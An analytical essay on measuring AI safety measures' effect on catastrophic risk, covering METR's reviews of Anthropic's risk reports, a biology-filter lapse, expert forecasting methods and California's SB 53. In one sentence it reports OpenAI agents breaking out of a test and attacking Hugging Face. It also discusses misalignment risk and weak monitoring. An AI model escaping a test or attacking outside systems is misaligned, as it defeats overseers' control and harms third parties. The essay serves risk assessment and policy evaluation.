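METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of the August argument on misalignment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

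The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but they thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

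This is a judgement about attribution, which is what anyone paying for safety work needs to know. Two models can pose exactly the same risk for very different reasons, as these invented figures show:

| | Weak model | Strong model with good protections |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dangerous misalignment | 50% | 2% |
| Chance that it could then cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it | 0.4% | 50% |
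| Chance that safeguards fail to stop it | 50% | 10% |
| **Risk of catastrophe** | **0.1%** | **0.1%** |
| Risk without the safeguards | 0.2% | 1% |

The safeguards reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points for the weak model and by 0.9 for the strong one. Alignment training may also have greatly reduced the strong model's risk by making dangerous misalignment rare. A risk report that gave only the final 0.1% would show none of this.

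The difference matters more when the models improve. If the weak model's successor were as capable as the strong model and nothing else changed, the risk would rise from 0.1% to 12.5%. METR described Anthropic's models as closer to the left-hand column, though it gave no such figures. A low rating of that kind is good news about the present, but it is poor evidence that the company's safety work has reduced the risk by much, and the rating may not stay low for long.

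Showing that a model has weak capabilities is also becoming harder. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were too few and too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

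METR (2026) had earlier reviewed the R&D section of the February report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

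By August, Anthropic said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated R&D. Readers who look only at whether assessors rate the risk as low can therefore miss disagreement about how close the models are to becoming dangerous.

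### Redactions and the reviewers' independence

METR had far more access for the November review, including a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which kinds of evidence were missing.

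The stated reason is plausible because publishing better research methods could increase the risk. But outsiders have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR says could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Redactions can also make a company look safer than it is. Based on examples redacted from the public version of the August report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

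Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and had it check a draft for omissions and misleading statements. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model's review called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also objected that the company had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about alignment when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. They are useful because people with access can check them, but a review by one of the models under assessment can't replace an independent one.

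Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are currently too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants as much of the underlying evidence as possible to be published. Outside investigators would also produce and publish new evidence, so that other scientists could judge both the companies and the investigators. The redactions in METR's November assessment show how difficult publication is when the best evidence is also commercially valuable.

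METR's independence is in dispute. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with such ties. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It has also received $10 million from a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

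In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk assessors and kept no veto over what they publish about risk, Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. This addresses part of the criticism, but six people are very few for a company with thousands of employees, and Anthropic can still revoke their access.

METR's criticisms of Anthropic are better evidence of its independence than its repeated agreement that the risk is low. If the risk really was low, an independent reviewer and a friendly one would both agree. But a reviewer who mainly wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have called the company's evidence inadequate or suggested that it had missed its own warning threshold. That makes METR's published reasoning worth taking seriously, but METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust,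 which helps govern the company, can require an external review of a risk report, but it hadn't done so when the August report appeared.

### Eleven months without a biology filter

The August report also disclosed an accidental gap in one of Anthropic's main safeguards, the classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers. A single software setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging, which is the kind of shared fault that defeats an argument from repeated attempts.

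Anthropic later used a model to search every message the contractors had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

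This episode is a poor natural experiment on removing a safeguard, because Anthropic should have expected to find nothing whether the filter was valuable or useless. A filter can prevent harm only if somebody tries to cause it, and there may have been no such person among the contractors. Even if all 50,000 had been biologists, the chance of finding a would-be attacker among them in eleven months would have been only about 1.4%, at the rate of 0.3 per million a year in GovAI's bioterrorism model.

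If a perfect search of 50,000 people found no attackers, the upper bound on their frequency would still be about 60 per million by the rule of three, which is 200 times the rate GovAI assumed for biologists. The actual search was imperfect because a model selected which transcripts people would read.

The contractors aren't a good sample of attackers either. A serious group might have placed someone at a vendor if it had known about the gap, but the gap wasn't public. People do make worrying requests elsewhere. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research into making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The block doesn't show that the filter prevented an attack, since the applicant may have had no harmful intent or may have found help elsewhere.

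The deliberate attempts to get dangerous answers could reveal more about the filter. Anthropic has roughly 380 flagged transcripts from these exercises, all produced without blocking. Researchers could estimate how much help the filter prevents by having experts judge how useful the answers would have been to an attacker, then sending the same requests through the filter. This would not show how many attackers would switch to another model.

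Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it now considers it more likely that similar problems remain undiscovered. It also revised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", because the earlier report hadn't considered the contractor platforms. An estimate of a safeguard's effect should therefore include the chance that it isn't running where the company thinks it is.

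### Whether a safety-focused developer reduces the risk

Even a perfect risk report on Anthropic's models wouldn't show whether the world is safer because the company exists. The August report includes a section on the benefits of operating at the frontier of AI development. Amodei defended the same strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", in an October reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei says Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that a leading company can build AI responsibly, and that this works far better from the frontier than from behind it.

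As evidence, Amodei lists decisions that he says cost Anthropic a lot commercially. The company supported California's Senate Bill 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, installed very strict biology filters and delayed a Mythos model. It also supports export controls and refuses to sell to companies based in China.

Calvin had pointed out that Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and spends heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and that Claude now leads 26% of its AI development tasks. He also noted that the company dropped its unilateral commitment to pause and circulated a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei replied that the investments are ordinary business and that the company changed the pause commitment because it needed flexibility, but he conceded that it could have handled the bill better.

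*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, challenges AI leaders' argument that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares is unsure whether that could justify building a technology that threatens everyone's life. But he argues that anyone who builds it for that reason has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make building it seem necessary.

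Neither Amodei's list nor Calvin's measures an effect on risk. Sacrifices are some evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say, but even a large sacrifice can achieve little. For example, the law might have passed without Anthropic, and its rivals might have installed similar filters anyway. On the other hand, if Anthropic had never existed, its researchers and investors might have sped up AI at another company.

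Suppose that rivals copying Anthropic's safety practices lowers the total risk by 1.5 percentage points, that the company's contribution to faster progress adds 1 point, and that its own models add 0.3. Its existence then reduces the risk by 0.2 points. If its contribution to faster progress adds 1.5 points instead, its existence increases the risk by 0.3. The company's risk reports deal mainly with the risk from its own models. Nobody has measured the other two effects, which are larger in this example and determine whether the company raises or lowers the total risk.

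Comparing a company's models with those its rivals already offer doesn't solve the problem, because several developers of equally dangerous models could each truthfully report adding little risk while the total risk was high, as with the ten copies of GPT-2. Estimating Anthropic's net effect would mean judging how its competitors, governments and investors would have behaved without it, and the company has no special information about that.

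## Estimates by experts and forecasters

When neither experiments nor history can provide a probability, researchers can ask well-informed people for one. If each person gives two probabilities, one with an intervention and one without it, the difference is an estimate of risk reduction. These answers are only opinions, though, and people can easily misread a question about cause and effect.

### A survey on biological risk

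The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) is the study that comes closest to estimating the effect of a safety measure. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates assuming that AI had reached certain abilities, or that certain protections were in place.

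| Assumption | Experts' median annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but protections are in place | 0.4% |

The protections require developers to keep the most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody can download them, and to guard them against "jailbreaks", prompts that bypass a model's rules. Companies that make custom DNA and other nucleic acids must also screen their customers and orders.

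The estimate with protections belongs with the 1.25%, so the implied reductions are:

- absolute risk reduction = 1.25% − 0.4% = 0.85 percentage points, or 85 basis points
- relative risk reduction = 0.85 / 1.25 = 68%

The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the 0.4% soon after the 1.5%, and a reader who subtracted the two would get a reduction of 1.1 percentage points, or 73%. The superforecasters gave similar answers about AI's abilities and also expected the protections to reduce the risk substantially.

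A perfect safeguard would coincidentally also achieve 85 basis points in GovAI's model of bioterrorism. The match is weak confirmation, because Righetti considered a narrower danger and drew partly on a forecasting survey that the same institute helped run.

The 85 basis points are the effect of the whole package, so nobody can credit them to the filters or the screening alone. They are also a difference between two medians, which can be far from the reduction a typical expert expects. For example, three experts might think the protections would lower the risk from 0.5% to 0.4%, from 1.25% to 1.2% and from 5% to 0.3%. The medians fall from 1.25% to 0.4%, as in the survey, but the median reduction is only 10 basis points. Calculating each person's reduction first and then taking the median avoids this problem.

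Experts disagree widely about the baseline risk. A later survey by the same institute asked 77 people about a slightly wider event, an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or causes $1 trillion in damage. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) again reports a median of 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Even if everyone in that range agreed that a measure removes 68% of the risk, their estimates of the absolute reduction would run from about 0.34 to 68 basis points.

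The later survey also casts some doubt on the 1.5%. Most experts in the first study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to TIME, they answered between December 2024 and February 2025, and OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April. If the conditional forecast was sound, and forecasters knew about o3, their baseline should have risen towards 1.5%. The 77 people in the later survey, which began after August 2025, still gave 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because they were mostly or entirely different people and companies had added safeguards in the meantime. But the gap may also arise because people overreact when asked to imagine one striking ability. The institute said it planned to ask the original experts again, which would be a better test.

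### How accurate forecasters have been about AI

Parry and colleagues also asked their 77 forecasters (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, in which access to AI models produced no significant improvement. The table shows their median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks, and the effect those medians imply.

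| | Internet only | Internet and models | Implied effect of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points, or 2.3 times |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points, or 2 times |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points, or 1.3 times |
| **Actual result** | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points, or 0.8 times |

The superforecasters came closest to the two groups' success rates, and the virologists did worst despite knowing the most about the work. But for judging an intervention, the difference it makes matters more than the success rates themselves. The virologists greatly overestimated novices in both groups, but they expected the smallest relative benefit from AI, which was closest to the observed ratio. The trial was too small to rule out the doubling that superforecasters expected. It is therefore better evidence about which forecasters can predict novices' success rates than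 about which can predict how much AI raises them. The differences between the groups of forecasters were also statistically uncertain.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of answers also narrowed considerably, but the forecasters had seen each other's estimates too, so some of the new agreement may be imitation.

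Parry and colleagues then asked how the risk would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models found more uplift. This is a rare attempt to convert an intermediate outcome into a probability of catastrophe. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. On these forecasts, a safeguard that brought success back down from 25% to 5% would reduce the risk by 0.4 percentage points, assuming that attackers had no other model to turn to and that a high success rate raised the forecast only because of what those novices could do. But forecasters may also have taken a high success rate as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general.

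The largest record of forecasts about global catastrophes comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022. The outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares those outcomes with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

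*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes similar mistakes in two earlier contests run by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks in the first contest, then underestimated it again in the second after seeing how wrong they had been. AI experts did even worse than the forecasters in that contest.

The biology results don't support correcting for this by raising every estimate of AI risk. Forecasters thought AI would take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, but they overestimated how much AI would help novices in the lab. An estimate of catastrophic risk depends on both kinds of judgement, so the errors could partly cancel out or one could outweigh the other.

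Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen. A rule that always predicts "no catastrophe" will score very well until a catastrophe happens, so a good score on such questions is poor evidence that a forecaster can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

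The tournament's organisers hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust, but they found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about existential risk by 2100. More questions will have answers in 2030. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that after four months of exchanging arguments neither group had materially changed the other's views.

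### Scoring forecasts by what other forecasters say

A forecasting contest normally pays people for being right, which gives them a reason to work hard and report what they believe. This doesn't work for estimating how much a safeguard reduced extinction risk, because nobody ever learns the answer. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a substitute in which the organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast.

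The method rewards agreement, so it relies on participants agreeing on the truth. If everyone expects the others to try to be accurate, the best way to match them is to be accurate too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a "Schelling point", an answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can also settle on a careless answer. In one of the paper's examples, three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all do the research and answer 500 million, do a quick search and answer 100 million, or do nothing and answer zero. In each case, no one would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer remains stable if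 everyone knows that at least one participant always works hard, and if everyone who works hard expects to reach the same conclusion. The tournament's four months of discussion showed that the second condition is hard to meet for AI.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions whose answers would be known at the end of the month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups. The first group could win a prize for forecasts close to the actual outcomes, the second for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the outcomes group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which also scored people's ranges of uncertainty, the panel group did slightly worse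 than the outcomes group.

So rewarding people for predicting good forecasters' answers works nearly as well as rewarding them for predicting the truth, at least for short-term questions. However, the experiment did not test the hardest case, which is questions that never get an answer. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so the second group's target was tied to reality. When a question never gets an answer, each team can only aim to predict the other team's forecasts.

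The second study was closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19, first as things stood and then under each of 13 policies or packages of policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000 in 2020. This was fewer than the total they expected from the package's measures separately, so they had allowed for overlap between measures, which most expert surveys ignore.

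Later research supported some of the ranking. The forecasters expected little from banning gatherings of more than 50 people, and a later analysis of 114 areas in Europe also found such restrictions among the least effective. They ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though most real orders were less strict than the one in the tournament.

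Both teams badly underestimated the epidemic. The median forecast was about 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021. Almost 379,000 people died in 2020, and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Underestimating deaths also distorts the estimated effect of each policy. The forecasters thought a mask mandate would save about 30,000 lives, roughly 11% of the deaths they expected. If that proportion was right, the mandate would have saved about 40,000. The teams' forecasts agreed closely, probably because both teams had read the same published models and news, so comparing the forecasts would not have revealed the error.

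Karger and colleagues list four ways for the method to fail. Forecasters may be lazy, they may collude with a friend on the other team, they may adjust for a bias they expect in others, and they may suppress information that the other team lacks. A small calculation shows how strong the last two effects can be. If someone cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π, and loses by the square of each error, their best report is

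(α × own belief + π × expected median of the other team) / (α + π)

A forecaster who believes a risk is 5% but expects the other team to say 1% will report 3% if stating their own belief and winning the prize matter equally to them, and 1.4% if the prize matters nine times as much. In a survey after the COVID-19 tournament, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average.

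The suggested remedy for private information is to use large teams. If each member has a 10% chance of finding a fact, a team of 50 has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. That works for a fact reported in an obscure newspaper article, but not for one that only a company's staff could know. For example, an employee who had discovered that Anthropic's biology filter wasn't running on its contractor platforms would have lost money by letting this affect a forecast, since no outsider could have found out.

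People can also be wrong about what their peers think. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computer systems that might have experiences, AI specialists guessed their own group's median answer to a question about timing. Their average guess was 32%, but the actual median was 50%. If they had reported what they expected their peers to say instead of their own views, the estimate would have been 18 points too low, and nothing would have revealed the mistake.

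### Weighting experts by their record

Another approach keeps each person's opinion but gives more weight to people who have done well on questions with known answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known version, which analysts have used for nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. Experts first answer "seed" questions from their field, to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each quantity, they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and the 50th 45% of the time, and so on.

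The analyst then calculates two scores. Calibration is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were correct would show at least as large a mismatch by chance. Information measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a chosen cutoff. Calibration usually dominates because it varies much more. The table shows it for three experts who answer 20 seed questions, with the misses split evenly between too high and too low and the other answers split evenly around the median:

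| True values outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 1.0 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

If all three experts give equally narrow ranges, the first gets ten times the weight of the second, and the third has almost no influence. Cooke's method therefore rewards experts who judge their own uncertainty accurately. Unlike reciprocal scoring, it gives experts no reason to imitate the majority, so a well-calibrated dissenter can outweigh the rest of the panel.

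The method fails when skill at the seed questions doesn't carry over to the question of interest. An engineer can test experts on pipe failures before asking about a rarer kind of pipe failure. For AI catastrophe, the available seed questions concern things like benchmark scores, company revenue and laboratory trials. In the 2022 tournament, researchers found no link between accuracy on questions like these and beliefs about long-term risk, so weighting experts by that accuracy might shift the estimate arbitrarily. With few seed questions, an expert can also get most of the weight by luck.

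Parry and colleagues took a similar but simpler approach, examining the outbreak estimates of the 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts). Their median was 0.18% rather than 0.3%. The middle half of their answers still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold range, so choosing the best forecasters settled little of the disagreement.

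### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal effect

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome given that something else happens. The difference between the forecast risk of a catastrophe if a law passes and the risk if it doesn't may not equal the law's effect, even when both forecasts are accurate. Governments often pass laws because danger has risen, and in that case a law's passage is evidence of higher risk even if the law helps.

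Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates. A forecaster who is convinced that mandates save lives may still predict more deaths in a year with a mandate, because governments are most likely to impose one during a severe outbreak.

The same thing can happen with an AI law. In this invented case, high and low danger are equally likely, and the law removes a quarter of the risk in both:

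| | High danger | Low danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 10% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 7.5% | 1.5% |

If the law passes, there is an 80% chance that danger is high, so the risk is 0.8 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 1.5% = 6.3%. If it doesn't pass, there is a 20% chance that danger is high, so the risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but comparing them makes the law appear to add 2.7 percentage points of risk. On average, the law actually lowers the risk from 6% to 4.5%.

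The bias can also run the other way. If competent governments are more likely to pass the law and also handle emergencies better, a conditional forecast will overstate the law's effect. Both problems could affect the 2025 biorisk survey. A world in which major economies require DNA screening may be one that has just had a near miss, or one where countries are unusually good at cooperating. Some experts may have imagined one of these worlds, while others may have added the protections to the world as they knew it.

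*Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (2013) makes the same distinction with the price of coffee. An economist who observes a price of $7 can infer something about the other forces in the market. If a government fixes the price at $7, the economist can't make that inference, and so should predict a different level of demand.

One remedy, used by Karger and colleagues, is to ask forecasters to assume that a policy takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same for the moment, so they don't have to wonder what made it pass. The estimated effect still depends on what the policy is compared with. In the invented case, the overall risk is 4.95% when politics takes its normal course, because the law already tends to pass when danger is high. Imposing the law regardless of the danger lowers the risk to 4.5%, which is 0.45 points below the risk under normal politics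 and 1.5 points below the risk with no such law. A campaigner deciding whether to push for the law needs the smaller figure, while a historian assessing what the law achieved needs something closer to the larger one.

Nobody can check a forecast of what a policy would do if the policy never takes effect. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) treats this as a general problem with forecasts that influence events. For example, a prediction of rising COVID-19 cases may lead to restrictions that prevent the rise and make the prediction wrong. Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting what would happen under each possible response, but only the forecast for the response people chose can be tested.

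Randomised decisions would solve both problems in principle. In a "decision market", people bet on the outcome of each option, and an organisation uses the prices to choose between the options. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that if the organisation always picks the option with the best forecast, participants don't always have a reason to be honest. For instance, someone can exaggerate the dangers of an option without losing money, because the organisation will reject that option and cancel the bets on it. The solution is to give every option some chance of selection and scale up the payoffs for unlikely ones. If an option has a 5% chance, bets on it pay 20 times as much if the organisation chooses it, so the incentive to be honest is the same for every option.

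Choosing the policy at random also makes it independent of the level of danger. If a lottery decided whether the law in the example passed, danger would be high half the time with or without the law. The conditional forecasts would then be 4.5% and 6%, and the difference between them would be the law's true effect.

Few legislatures would choose at random whether to pass a safety law, but a regulator with too few inspectors could reasonably choose at random which developers to audit first, and ask forecasters to predict the number of serious incidents at each. That would work for incidents that happen every year. But forecasts of the catastrophe itself might not be resolved for decades, and nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction.

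### Rankings of mitigations and research areas

Most expert surveys on AI safety measures don't ask for probabilities. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 measures. The experts thought many were effective and technically feasible, and favoured incident reporting with security information sharing, as well as independent audits and risk assessments before release. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of reliability and security research.

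Such rankings can be useful for narrowing a long list, and experts may find it easier to rank audits above watermarks than to estimate how much more audits reduce risk. The answers also depend on who takes part and how the organisers word the questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection and anchoring among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Selection is a particular concern here because specialists have usually chosen their area because they think it is important. Questioning the same people repeatedly, as the Forecasting Research Institute now does with a panel on AI progress, helps to separate changes of mind from changes in who answered.

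A ranking doesn't show how much each measure reduces the risk. Measures that score 4.5, 4.3 and 4.1 out of 5 might reduce it by 40, 3 and 2 basis points, or by 4, 3 and 2, or by almost nothing. Rankings also usually leave out cost. If the first measure costs $100 million and removes 4 basis points, and the third costs $5 million and removes 2, the third removes ten times as much risk per dollar.

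Scores for separate measures also don't show how much the measures overlap. A government that already requires audits before release might gain little from adding risk assessments, even if experts rank the two first and second. The COVID-19 tournament handled this better because its forecasters estimated the effect of every policy and package in the same unit, deaths. A survey on AI could also account for overlap by naming the measures already in force and asking each expert how much adding one more would change the probability of a defined catastrophe by a given year.

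## Looking back at laws, research and grants

Forecasters have to imagine what a safety measure will do. Once a legislature has passed a law or a donor has spent a grant, evaluators have documents, dates and witnesses to work from. They still can't observe what would have happened without the law or grant, and they can't average over many similar cases because there is only one California and one OpenAI.

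### Finding causes in a single case

In process tracing, an evaluator lists rival explanations for an outcome, works out what evidence each would leave, and looks for evidence that fits only one. Suppose a developer publishes a safety plan after a state passes a law requiring one. The law may have caused this, or the developer may have been about to publish anyway.

Two kinds of evidence are especially useful. An explanation must pass a "hoop test" to remain plausible, but passing proves little. A "smoking gun" almost proves an explanation, but its absence proves little. The table uses invented probabilities for an evaluator who starts out 50% confident that the law caused the plan:

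| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the law was the cause | Chance if it wasn't | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test: staff began the plan after the bill appeared | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun: a memo says the company is publishing only because of the law | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |

The claim that California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) led Anthropic to write its safety policy fails a hoop test of this kind, because the first version came out in 2023, two years before the state passed the law. The law may still be a reason Anthropic keeps the policy. To find out, an evaluator would need internal documents or frank interviews, which companies seldom offer.

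The evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis for programmes that work alongside many other causes. An evaluator sets out a theory of change, collects evidence for each link in it and writes an account of how the programme contributed. They then gather more evidence on the weakest links and on other possible explanations, and revise the account. The method requires a theory specific enough to be wrong and an evaluator willing to look for rival causes. The usual conclusion is that the programme was one necessary part of a group of causes that together produced the outcome, but this doesn't show how large its contribution was.

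Comparison groups can provide a size. Suppose firms covered by a law increase the share of their models that they test for weapons risks from 40% to 80%, while similar firms elsewhere go from 35% to 60%. The estimated effect is

(80 − 40) − (60 − 35) = 15 percentage points

This assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the law, which is more believable if they had improved at the same rate for years before it.

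Few firms build frontier AI models, which leaves little to compare, and they sell much the same models everywhere. If a Californian law changes how a company trains a model, users in Texas and Japan get the changed model too. Firms too small for the law to cover make a poor control group because they also build weaker models. Other states may not go without similar rules for long. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 has already inspired such rules in New York and Illinois.

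Release dates do vary between places. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published by GovAI in June 2026, covers new models that companies released late or not at all in those markets. The UK isn't subject to the EU's AI Act, so if a model came equally late to both, the Act would be a less likely reason for the delay. But even a well-measured delay would reveal little about catastrophic risk, because a model that nobody in Europe can use could still help someone elsewhere start an epidemic that reaches Europe.

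### What studies of AI laws have measured

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). One of its aims is to produce evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an approach in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. It is therefore fair to judge the law partly by whether officials have learned anything because of it.

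When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, California said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A count of reports under the law would therefore have missed the attack. Such counts are also hard to interpret, because a rise from five reports to twenty could mean that more incidents occurred or that companies reported them more honestly.

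The attack may have changed more minds than the law did. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification, wider incident reporting and kill switches, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. If the recommendations lead to a stronger law, SB 53 might deserve some credit for giving legislators something to amend. A contribution analysis could examine that effect, but a study of the law's first year would miss it.

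The choice of counterfactual is also debatable. In 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut models down. Pho reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have chosen the original version. SB 53 could make risk lower than it would be with no law, but higher than it would have been under SB 1047.

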